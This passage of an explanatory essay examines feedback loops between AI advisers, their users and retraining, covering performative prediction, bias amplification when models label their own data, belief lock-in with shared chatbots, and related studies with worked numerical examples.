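The calculation with outside facts also supports a more hopeful view of return loops. The baker's bank balance does not depend on her opinion or the chatbot's, so each round gives them both a chance to find a mistake. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust unhelpful models only when they found out the right answers.

Models also seem to need outside information to improve their answers. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, models made their answers worse in every case tested when they revised them using only their own feedback. Feedback from a larger model improved the answers of one small model but not those of an even smaller one, so a model has to be capable enough to use a correction.

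The user also has to report the result, and the result has to be evidence about the advice. The baker's revenue would have exposed the problem, but she reported only that sales were up. Even the number of loaves sold is weak evidence if her weekly sales typically vary by about 20 loaves by chance. She would need about 32 weeks at each price to clearly distinguish a difference of 10 loaves from that variation, and by then she might have acted on several more rounds of advice. Results are most useful for correcting mistakes when they arrive quickly and depend mostly on the decision, as when a program either runs or crashes.

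A mistaken prediction can cause the result that seems to confirm it, as when a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a high interest rate that causes the default.

### Physicians with an AI listening in

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which physicians received advice while they were still gathering information. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of these, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

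Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis listed was also correct more often (57.0% compared with 47.8%), but that difference could be due to chance. The cases were deliberately difficult and the physicians could not look anything up, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic might be smaller.

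The assistant also ran unseen in the other 120 consultations, which provided a baseline. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% when they couldn't. The 17-point difference suggests over-reliance, but it could also be chance, since the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8 points.

Physicians may have made the same errors as suggestions they could not see because the assistant's only input was the consultation. A physician who suspected the wrong disease and asked mainly about its symptoms could lead the assistant to the same wrong diagnosis. When the suggestions were visible, they could also influence the physician's next questions.

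The study did not measure whether the assistant changed the questions physicians asked. Consultations with it lasted about 11% longer, which could mean more questions or just more reading. The assistant's accuracy is weak evidence against a large effect on questioning. Its main suggestion was wrong in 36% of consultations where physicians could see it and 39% where they could not. If its prompts had led to much more informative questions, the gap should have been larger, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers have transcripts of the consultations, so they could count the questions.

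Each consultation also ended with a diagnosis, so no simulated patient took a treatment and came back. The physicians drew from the same 40 cases, so each case came up six or seven times on average, but the study did not report how far consultations on the same case diverged. Laban and colleagues measured divergence from identical starts, but with a simulated user who never acted on the advice. To measure divergence when people act on advice and return, researchers could give many people the same business or medical crisis and let them act over several rounds, some with an AI adviser and some without. If outcomes vary more with the adviser than without, the advice amplifies small early differences between people, and if they vary less, it reduces them.

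## What happens when an AI is retrained on decisions it influenced?

The baker's chatbot stays the same between conversations, even if her situation changes. In a retraining loop, the model changes too, because developers train the next version on data that the last version helped produce. Perdomo and colleagues introduced a theory of this problem, called performative prediction, in 2020. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative statement, such as "I promise", performs an action instead of describing one.

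A prediction can change the data so that they fit it better, as when a bank charges a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, and the rate then causes the default. A prediction can also make the data fit it less well. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that predicts which road will be the fastest. So many drivers may then take that road that it is no longer the fastest.

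### Retraining a single number

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk at all. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest rate enough to add e points to the default rate. If the bank fits each new version to the default rate under the last one, then:

next prediction = 10 + e × last prediction

If e is 0.5 and the first version predicts 0%, later versions predict 10%, 15%, 17.5% and so on, settling at 20%. In general, the stable point is 10/(1 − e) percent. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by e, so e is the loop's gain.

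Once the model predicts 20%, exactly 20% of borrowers default, so comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal no error. But half of those defaults happen only because the predictions raised interest rates.

When people react against a prediction, e is negative. Suppose a navigation system predicts how many minutes slower than usual a road will be. If it predicts no delay, the road is 10 minutes slower than usual, and each minute of predicted delay keeps away enough drivers to save 1.2 minutes, so e is −1.2. If the first version predicts 0, the next four predict 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.9, and the swings keep widening. A prediction of about 4.5 minutes is still a stable point, but retraining from any other prediction moves the system further from it. On a real road, the swings would stop growing once the road was empty or full.

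### When retraining settles

A real model has many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and it affects a whole set of data instead of one average. Write θ for the parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once people use that model. The data's sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model changes:

distance from D(θ) to D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance from θ to θ′

The distance between two sets of data is, roughly, how far the average data point would have to move to turn one set into the other. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if:

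ε < γ/β

Both γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. A high γ means the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values, so those values shift less when the data change. A high β means a small change in the data can change the slope of the loss a lot, so the best values can shift further. Retraining therefore settles when the model and the data each respond weakly to changes in the other. In the one-number example, if the bank minimises the squared error, γ and β are equal and the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1.

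The theorem guarantees that retraining settles below this limit, but some loops also settle above it. The theorem also assumes that the data depend only on the current model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the standard theory treats people as reacting to each version as if it were the first. This assumption fails when people have grown to trust an adviser or lost the skill to check it.

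### Stable points that are bad or missing

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but not necessarily the best overall. To find the best overall, which Kehrenberg and colleagues call performatively optimal, a developer would have to test every possible model on the data that model would produce. Retraining doesn't do this, because it only uses data from models already in use.

The stable and optimal models are close together when the data are not very sensitive to the model. With higher sensitivity they can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a loop's only stable model can even be the worst possible choice.

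Suppose a streaming service decides how heavily to promote a new musician. A promotion level of x creates listener interest of 0.75x, and profit is promotion times interest, minus half the square of promotion. At a promotion level of 2, interest is 1.5 and profit is 1. The service fits its model to that interest and lowers promotion to 1.5, which would be the best level if interest stayed the same. But interest falls to about 1.1 and profit to 0.56. Each retraining repeats the mistake of treating interest as fixed, so promotion, interest and profit all shrink towards zero, even though any other level of promotion would earn more than zero promotion does.

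The predictions in a loop may also never settle. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. Suppose 60% of a group graduate without help and 80% with it, and a school helps them only if the model predicts a rate below 70%. The first version, trained on students who got no help, predicts 60%, so the school helps and 80% graduate. The next version, trained on those students, predicts 80%, so the school stops helping and 60% graduate. The versions keep alternating, and each one fits its training data perfectly but is wrong by 20 percentage points about the next students.

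*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that repeatedly replacing a risk score that prompts people to intervene can make its real performance worse, even as the methods for fitting it improve. This happens because each new model is fitted to outcomes that the interventions have changed, as if those outcomes showed the risk without intervention.

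*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that choosing randomly among several models can restore a form of stability. In the school example, one version could predict just under 70% and another just over it, and the school could use each for a random half of the students. Half would then get help, and an average of 70% would graduate, so both versions would be about right on average. The predictions would be stable, but the other half of the students would be denied help.

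### When the person's decision becomes the label

In these examples, the developer eventually sees the real outcome, such as a default or a graduation, but developers of many AI advisers see only the person's decision. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) adapts the theory to this case. Its example is a hypothetical healthcare company that trains a model on doctors' diagnoses because establishing the true ones would cost too much. The AI's advice can change which disease the doctor records without changing which disease the patient has.

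Let u be the quality of the model and f(u) the quality of the decisions people make with its help. Both measure closeness to the ground truth, which the company cannot see. If the next model copies those decisions perfectly, its quality is f(u), people using it make decisions of quality f(f(u)), and so on.

The graph of this process has u on the horizontal axis and f(u) on the vertical axis. A 45-degree line through the origin marks the points where decisions are as good as the advice. Where the curve is above the line, people improve on the model and the next version is better, while below the line they make the results worse and the next version is worse too. Each crossing is a stable point, because f(u) = u there and the next model is as good as the last. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the line at least once, because it cannot start below the lowest possible quality or end above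 the highest.

For the person in the earlier example of 100 cases, who accepted 95% of right advice and rejected 30% of wrong advice, the curve is:

f(u) = 0.95u + 0.3(1 − u) = 0.3 + 0.65u

When the model is right on about 86% of cases, the person's decisions are equally accurate, so retraining on them leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. If the first model is right on 60% of cases, the next three versions are right on about 69%, 75% and 79%. If the first model is right on 99%, the next three are right on about 94%, 91% and 89%. Repeated retraining on the same person's decisions would therefore improve the poor model and damage the excellent one until both were right on about 86%. At that point the person still changes some answers, but corrects about 4.3 errors in every 100 cases and introduces just as many.

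### Two similar starts, two different ends

A straight line that is not itself the 45-degree line can cross it only once. For several stable points, the curve has to bend, which means that people's habits must change with the quality of the advice. Perhaps they check a good model's answers carefully but follow a mediocre one into mistakes that they would not have made alone. An invented curve shows what could happen:

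f(u) = u − 5(u − 0.5)(u − 0.7)(u − 0.9)

It crosses the 45-degree line at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose two companies with this curve release models of quality 0.69 and 0.71.

| Retrainings | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.690 | 0.710 |
| 5 | 0.675 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.760 |
| 15 | 0.573 | 0.827 |
| 20 | 0.514 | 0.886 |

The first company's model ends at a quality of 0.5 and the second's at 0.9. The first retraining changes each model's quality by 0.002, so even a company that could measure quality might miss the change.

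The slope of the curve at a crossing is the gain there. It is 0.6 at the outer two crossings, so small errors shrink by 40% on each pass. At the middle crossing, where quality is 0.7, it is 1.2, so small errors grow by 20%. A model exactly at that crossing would stay there, but any disturbance would send it towards one of the outer two.

Real models also do not copy people's decisions perfectly. Sühr and colleagues show that imperfect copying tilts the 45-degree line, which moves the stable points. On the invented curve, if every new model came out 0.01 worse than the decisions it learned from, the dividing point would move from 0.70 to about 0.75, and both companies would decline. Copying can also remove errors. If doctors' mistakes follow no pattern, a model fitted to thousands of their decisions may be more accurate than the doctors.

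### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues measured part of a real curve using answers from 1,289 of the 1,408 people they recruited online. Each person solved ten knapsack problems, choosing from 18 items of different weights and values to get the highest total value within a weight limit. People find these problems hard, but a computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could score each answer as a percentage of the best possible value.

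Some participants worked alone, while others saw suggestions from one of six models that scored between 72% and 92% on their own. People scored 90.9% without a model, 89.4% with the worst model and 92.6% with the best. The worst model may have slightly lowered their scores, but that difference could be due to chance.

People scored much higher than the weaker models, so the curve was above the 45-degree line for most of the range. With the 92% model, they scored only half a point higher than the model, which was not a statistically significant difference, so Sühr and colleagues estimate a stable point near 92%. On this curve, retraining a 72% model would produce a version that scores about 89%, and people using that version would score about 92%.

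Bonuses made little difference to the scores of participants who worked alone. The researchers offered some of them 2, 10 or 20 pence for every percentage point they scored above 70%. Average scores were between 88.6% and 90.0% with these bonuses and 89.7% without one. This suggests that bonuses would not raise the curve, but nobody tested different bonuses on participants who saw the AI's suggestions.

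Participants could have done better with the same suggestions by always submitting the higher-value solution, since the screen showed the value of both their own and the model's. They sometimes submitted the lower one, and they lost more value this way as the models improved. People followed better models more often, but when they didn't, their own answer was more likely to be worse than the model's.

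This experiment is weaker evidence about retraining than about how people respond to advice. Nobody retrained a model on the participants' answers and gave it to new participants. Sühr and colleagues inferred the whole loop from a single round, and they trained all six models on optimal solutions instead of human ones. A model trained on human answers might make the same mistakes as people, who would find those mistakes harder to spot. The curve could therefore be lower even for a model with the same score. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that two equally good models can lead to different decisions.

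The stable point itself is also uncertain. The experiment included no model above 92%, so the data do not show the curve crossing the line. On the share of problems solved optimally, rather than the value achieved, people improved on every model, and the tested range contained no stable point. People solving knapsack problems also see the value of each answer immediately, whereas a doctor choosing between two diagnoses does not.

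### When a model labels its own training data

People do not always review a model's output before it becomes training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies what happens when some users post photos online that a model has tagged, and developers later collect those photos to train the next version.

In their simplest example, a dataset contains photos of female healthcare workers, and nothing in the images shows whether they are nurses or doctors. Two thirds of the photos are labelled "nurse". A model that always chooses the most likely label therefore labels every new photo "nurse". If it adds as many photos as the dataset already contains, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead labels a random two thirds of the new photos "nurse" keeps the share at 67%, although it gets more individual labels wrong. Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated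 a slight bias towards sad faces for the same reason as the first model.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far the bias can grow. Suppose that in each round people label m new examples and the model labels k, and that no version adds more than b to the bias in its training data. The total added bias then never exceeds:

b × (m + k)/m

The limit is 2b if the model labels half of the new examples and 5b if it labels 80%. The 5b limit is the same as in the earlier example of a loop that adds error b on every pass and has a gain of 0.8.

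They then tested this on photos of people doing various activities. For the activities that the dataset associated with women, 70% of the correct labels were female, but the first model gave a female label 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of retraining, that rate reached 95% when the model labelled half of the new photos and 97% when it labelled 80%. For activities that the dataset associated with men, the models' predictions also became more male. The first model had added 20 points of bias, so the limit was at least 40 points. This was too high to be useful, because the share of female labels could rise only 30 points, from 70% to 100%.

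The loop was much more stable when half the images showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.3 points when it labelled half of the new images and by 0.8 points when it labelled 80%. Its accuracy improved by 2.4 and 1.6 points respectively, because the training set grew tenfold. A company that tracked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

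Taori and Hashimoto also tested text from GPT-2, an early language model. When the model searched for the most probable continuation of a sentence, its text became more repetitive. The average number of quotation marks, which they used as a sign of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7, compared with 0.1 in the human text. When the model picked words at random according to their probabilities, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

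The experiments assume that the model labels a fixed share of the data and that nobody corrects its labels. Careful reviewers would slow the growth of the bias. But if reviewers mostly accept the model's labels, their own labels are closer to the model's than to those people would choose independently.

### What survives repeated retraining

Hardt (2026) argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a loop can recover useful information even if the model affects the data much more than anything else does, provided the data also contain a stable signal, a component that does not depend on the model. On a video platform, for example, a video's predicted watch time affects how prominently the platform shows it, and so how long people watch it. The video's quality also affects how long people watch, but it does not depend on the prediction.

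Hardt's rule extends the one-number example:

next prediction = (s + e × last prediction)/(1 + d)

Here s is the stable signal, which was 10 for the borrowers, and d is a penalty that developers add during training to discourage large predictions. The gain becomes e/(1 + d), so retraining settles when e is between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. In the navigation example, a penalty of 0.5 would change the gain from −1.2 to −0.8, and the swings would die out.

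However, the penalty makes the predictions inaccurate. The navigation system would settle on a predicted delay of about 3.7 minutes, while the actual delay would be about 5.6. Hardt shows that developers can correct for this by comparing three successive versions. In the borrower example, the predictions rose by 5 points and then by 2.5, so e must be 0.5 and the accurate stable prediction must be 20%. This calculation works only if nothing else changes in the meantime.

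The ranking of the predictions is more robust than their size. Suppose video A has a stable signal of 10 and video B a signal of 5, while e is 2. Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of 2, they settle at 10 and 5. Even if the first version predicts 0 for A and 100 for B, A overtakes B at the eighth retraining. With a penalty of 3, the predictions settle at 5 and 2.5, so A still ranks first.

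This ranking can fail if people respond more strongly to some predictions than to others. With no penalty, a signal of 10 and an e of 0.2 lead to a stable prediction of 12.5, while a signal of 5 and an e of 0.8 lead to 25. The worse video would then rank first permanently. Viewers, clients of human advisers and doctors using an AI rarely give every recommendation the same weight. A stable signal can also be wrong. If doctors consistently underrate women's pain, with or without the AI, retraining will preserve that bias as reliably as it preserves their knowledge.

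Hardt also applies the idea to language models that train on a mix of human text and text from earlier models. If each model reproduces its training data exactly and 20% of each round's data is fresh human text, the model's distance from human text shrinks by 20% per round. This is compatible with Taori and Hashimoto's results because Hardt's models add no new bias, so the error shrinks to zero, whereas models that always choose the most likely label add bias on every pass.

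Keeping all the old data makes the correction much slower. If each round adds 20% human text and 80% model text to a growing pool, halving the error eventually takes about 32 times as many rounds as have already passed. The human text must also be free of the model's influence, so a decision a person makes after seeing the AI's advice does not count as a fresh label.

### Why agreement can hide a decline

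Sühr and colleagues imagine a healthcare company that evaluates its model by how well it matches doctors' diagnoses. If each version copies the previous diagnoses perfectly, both companies on the invented curve would see perfect scores every time, even as the quality of one model fell to 0.5 and the other rose to 0.9.

The company could instead measure how often doctors agree with the current model's advice, but this can also be misleading. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and doctors accept 95% of its right answers and reject 30% of its wrong ones. They agree with it on 90 cases and get 82 right. A year later, the model hasn't changed, but doctors trust it more, accepting 99% of its right answers and rejecting only 10% of its wrong ones. Agreement rises to about 97 cases, but the doctors now get only about 81 right.

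In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much labels made with AI suggestions can inflate a model's score. Their experiment had 410 participants, most of whom labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, either GPT-4 or Llama.

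The researchers then scored the models on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

| Model | Score against unassisted labels | Score against labels made with its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama | 0.44 | 0.79 |

People chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and 81 to 87% when they saw its suggestions, though neither model had changed. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. The number of quotes given the label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19.

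Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, found a similar pattern among four policy experts who labelled topics in interview transcripts. Experts working alone agreed with 44% of the model's labels, and those who saw its suggestions agreed with 71%. The share of the experts' labels that the model had also chosen rose from 58% to 80%. These figures are rough because the study had only four experts, but they suggest the problem is not limited to inexperienced workers.

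The higher scores might be more accurate. Both tasks involved judgement, and the suggestions may have drawn people's attention to themes they had missed. In that case, the unassisted labels made the models look worse than they were. But the scores would also have risen if people had copied the models' mistakes. A company can count how often people change its model's answers, but it needs the ground truth for at least some cases to know whether those changes are corrections or new errors.

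## Can one shared adviser lead many users into the same error?

When people label data after seeing a model's suggestions, their agreement is not independent evidence that the model is right. Similarly, if an AI learns the opinions of a whole population of users and repeats them, each user may take the answer as confirmation from an outside source and count the same evidence twice.

Suppose a woman has evidence that makes her 60% confident in a claim, or odds of 1.5 to 1. An AI learns her opinion and repeats it. If she treats the answer as an independent source, she multiplies her odds by the AI's and gets 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If the AI then learns this new figure and she combines it with her own evidence again, she reaches 77% without any new evidence about the claim.

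An AI with many users can also pass real information between them, since each may know something the others don't. Whether they end up better informed depends on how much of what it tells them is repetition.

### The lock-in model

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group of people who share one AI but never talk to each other. They all want to estimate the same unknown number, such as the average benefit of a drug. In each round, every user takes a new measurement with some random error and combines all their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate. The AI then combines the users' estimates and sends the result back to everyone.

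Each estimate has a precision, the reciprocal of its variance, which represents how confident its holder is. The AI multiplies each user's precision by a trust weight λ₁, and each user multiplies the AI's precision by a trust weight λ₂. A weight of 0.1 means treating the other side's evidence as a tenth as strong as it claims to be. Leaving aside any evidence the AI has of its own:

user's precision = precision of own measurements + λ₂ × AI's last precision

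AI's precision = λ₁ × sum of the users' last precisions

If each of n users starts with one unit of precision, the AI collects nλ₁ units and each user gets back nλ₁λ₂. This product is the loop's gain. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's belief reaches the truth if the gain is 1 or less, and that nobody's does if it is greater than 1. For 100 users:

| Trust in each direction | Gain | One unit of old evidence after ten trips round the loop | Where beliefs settle |
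|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | The truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | The truth, with too much confidence on the way |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.73 | A confident error |

At a gain of 0.81, the echoes of each measurement fade, and new measurements gradually outweigh them. Users learn faster than they would alone because the AI passes on the other 99 users' measurements. At a gain of 1.21, old evidence grows by 21% on every trip while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the earliest measurements, including their random errors, come to dominate.

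The shared error can be small. At a gain of 1.21, the 100 users end up about as accurate as if they had pooled their first 21 rounds of measurements and then stopped learning. If a single measurement is typically off by 10 units, their final belief is typically off by only about 0.2. The greater danger is that their confidence keeps growing, so later evidence can't change their minds. If the first studies of a drug all overstated its benefit, such a group would keep believing them after better studies appeared.

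### Do the assumptions hold?

If trust weights stay the same as the group grows, the threshold seems easy to cross, since 100 users need weights of only just over 0.1. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that a poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averages its users' opinions, λ₁ is 1/n and the gain is λ₂, however many users there are. Beliefs then lock in only if users treat the AI's evidence as stronger than stated. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether an AI treats a million similar opinions as a million separate pieces of evidence.

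The model also assumes that nobody corrects for double counting. Treating related sources as independent is called correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several studies in which people did this. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in data from people who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. The responses raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%. People seemed to make some allowance for evidence they shared with the AI, but the data could not show how much.

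They also gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the weight that a perfectly rational person would. In Kong's model, a weak AI can make someone who ignores the overlap less accurate than they would be alone. But at this low weight, that happens only if the person already has more than about 86% of the AI's evidence. The measured overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for a smaller Llama model. An AI that learned mainly from its users' opinions could overlap with them much more.

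Lock-in can also occur when trust is low. If λ₂ is 0.285, which is only a rough translation between the two models, a group of 100 crosses the threshold when the AI's trust in each user exceeds 0.035.

Real AI systems also have evidence that does not come from users' opinions, such as whether a program runs. Qiu and colleagues list this among the forces that could prevent lock-in, but in their equations a steady supply of such evidence would not be enough. Even in the general version of the model, where every participant can take measurements, including the AI, the threshold for lock-in depends only on the trust weights. Above that threshold, the echoes grow exponentially and eventually outweigh any steady supply of evidence. Independent evidence would prevent lock-in only if it also led the AI to give less weight to users' opinions, or users to give less weight to the AI's.

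### Slower updates and local advisers

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find a different kind of threshold in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. In their model, each person starts with one piece of private information and gets no more. People then repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to with the output of an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. Everyone always ends up agreeing, so the question is how far the shared belief is from the average of all the original information.

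The population has a majority and a minority, and people listen mostly to their own group. Even without an AI, the majority's information counts for too much. An AI that updates quickly copies this distortion and feeds it back. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too quickly, essentially no way of weighting its training data improves the result across all the societies they consider. If it updates slowly enough, some weightings improve the result in all of them. These societies include very divided ones. For example, when the majority is twice the size of the minority, links within a group can be more than 40 times as likely as links between groups.

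The balance of the training data also matters. With the same two-to-one majority and equal reliance on the AI, it always makes the shared belief worse if the majority receives more than 80% of the training weight.

In this model, several local advisers, each trained on one topic, always do better than no adviser. Replacing them with one global adviser makes beliefs about at least one topic worse. This result assumes that each local adviser learns only from the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic. A local adviser trained on an uninformed group would not have the same advantage.

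### A hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debate forum on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model. The authority summarised the agents' opinions, but the agents were led to see it as an expert.

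Opinions became less diverse on all four topics, and each group ended near one extreme. On one topic, the average opinion started near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and rose to about 0.9 after 200 rounds.

Double counting cannot fully explain this extreme agreement. In the mathematical model, the group settles on a weighted average of its evidence, so it should have stayed near the middle. Since the agents and the authority were all copies of one language model, a slight bias in that language model could have pushed them all in the same direction. The researchers also told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce extreme agreement, but not that people would behave the same way.

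### Evidence from ChatGPT logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT on a third-party website over a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with broad themes near the root and specific ideas at the ends of the branches. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts picked from it at random were usually far apart on the tree. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

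They then checked whether the trend in diversity changed direction or speed when the website switched to a new version of the AI. Most other influences, such as the gradual arrival of new kinds of users, should not change abruptly on the same day. The trend turned downwards at all three switches that had enough data to test.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Both results are compatible with the downturns, because a downturn here can mean that diversity kept rising, but more slowly.

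Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users to see whether individuals' messages became less diverse after an update. All six tests gave results in that direction, but only two were statistically significant, and both used measures that the researchers considered secondary. The result for their main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

At best, this design can show that switching versions changed what people wrote about, but not that training on users' opinions caused the change, because a new version differs from the old one in many other ways. If it is better at some tasks, for example, people may bring it more of those tasks and fewer of others. The messages also aren't enough to tell whether anyone's beliefs changed, or whether those beliefs were wrong. A stronger test would randomly assign people to two versions that differ only in whether their training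 included recent conversations with users. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are in the best position to run such experiments.

### Tracing where a report came from

An AI could avoid some double counting if it knew which reports shared a source. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to use this information in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. Each prompt contained a series of reports and labelled each one as a new observation or a repetition of an earlier one. The training rewarded the models for keeping their estimates unchanged after a repetition and for changing them by the right amount after a new observation.

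The researchers then passed one piece of evidence through eight repetitions. With ordinary training, the two models' estimates drifted by an average of about 1.0 and 1.1 in log-odds, roughly equivalent to going from 50% confidence to 73% or 75%. The new training reduced this drift by 91% and 89%. The models still responded to new observations, and their errors in doing so fell by 41 to 44%, so they had not just learned to ignore everything.

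Simulated users in a feedback loop repeated the AI's claims more often when the AI was more confident. A new training method reduced drift and later errors by an average of 65 to 91%, depending on the model and the measure.

This method is hard to apply mainly because it relies on knowing the source of each report, which the prompts always supplied correctly. Someone who posts an opinion online rarely mentions that it came from a chatbot, and may not remember. The method would be easier to use inside a company whose software already records who wrote each report and what they based it on.

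### Would several AIs be safer?

Consulting different companies' models may do little to protect users from a shared error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts with errors this closely correlated reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors are uncorrelated.

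Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If three independent forecasters each give an event a 50% chance and it happens, their errors are identical. The figure therefore overstates how similarly the models reason, but a second or third model still seems to add much less protection than users would expect from a separate brand.

Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT's launch, but this is weak evidence of safety. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and it measured the later forecasts from February 2023, before any of the three tested models existed. The forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

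Real disagreement between AIs can also make people's decisions worse. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment on advice from several AIs. When five AIs were almost evenly split, their advice left people uncertain and led to worse decisions than clearer advice did.

### Groups of people with one adviser

A shared AI can also help people find information they would otherwise miss. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* with 138 three-person groups that had to choose the best of three job candidates. All members of a group saw some of the same facts about each candidate, and each member also had two facts that the others could not see. Each member's information favoured a different candidate, so they had to share it to find the best one.

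Some groups had a shared AI facilitator based on GPT-5. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and suggested alternatives when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It was not told which candidate was best. In other groups, each member had a private facilitator that did the same things. All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups with a shared facilitator and 26 of 46 with private ones, compared with 15 of 46 with no facilitator.

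Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without one. This suggests that the facilitator brought out independent evidence instead of repeating what everyone already believed. But a group counted as correct only if its members were unanimous, and groups with a facilitator reached unanimity more often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more agreement rather than better judgement. The experiment also covered only one discussion, with no retraining, so it did not test whether errors build up over time.

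### What recommender systems add

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) propose a field of research to study "human-AI coevolution", the process in which people and AI systems continually change each other. Most of the evidence in their paper, *Human-AI Coevolution*, comes from recommender systems, which suggest things such as products, songs and routes.

One common finding is the "diversity paradox", in which recommendations make each person's choices more varied but the population's choices less so. Suppose four people each listen to a single, different musician, and a recommender persuades all four to spend half their listening time on a fifth. Each person now listens to two musicians instead of one, but half of the group's listening goes to the same musician.

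Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reproduced the paradox with simulated shoppers in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for using physics to study society, presents it as a remarkable effect of recommendation. But in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) found that the first half of the paradox depends on how researchers measure it. They simulated shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records, and regularly retrained the recommender on the simulated choices. When they compared users at the end of the simulation, those who followed more recommendations had made more varied choices than those who followed fewer, but over time every group's choices became less varied.

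A survey taken on a single day could therefore suggest that recommendations broaden people's tastes while those tastes are narrowing. The share of recommendations that users followed had little effect on the long-term trend, so the recommender may not be the main cause of the narrowing. When simulated users chose for themselves, they mostly picked items that were already popular or that they had chosen before, which could also narrow their choices.

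Shared advice about routes can be wrong for everyone who follows it. To help drivers avoid a congested highway in 2017, navigation apps sent so many of them through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. Unlike an AI that learns only from opinions, a navigation app can measure the resulting traffic and change its advice, although it can overcorrect.

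Pedreschi and colleagues say researchers can't find out how often such loops correct themselves without records of what a system recommended, how people responded and how the company retrained the system on those responses. Technology companies own most of these data and rarely publish them.

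## What have these loops done in real institutions?

Tracing a whole loop requires records of what the system advised, what people did, what resulted and which results went back into the system. Few institutions keep all of these records. The table shows how a loop can close in five settings.

| Setting | Advice | Decision | What goes on record | What returns to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
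| Housing market | A home's estimated value | What to ask and what to pay | Listings and sales | Those prices, in new estimates |
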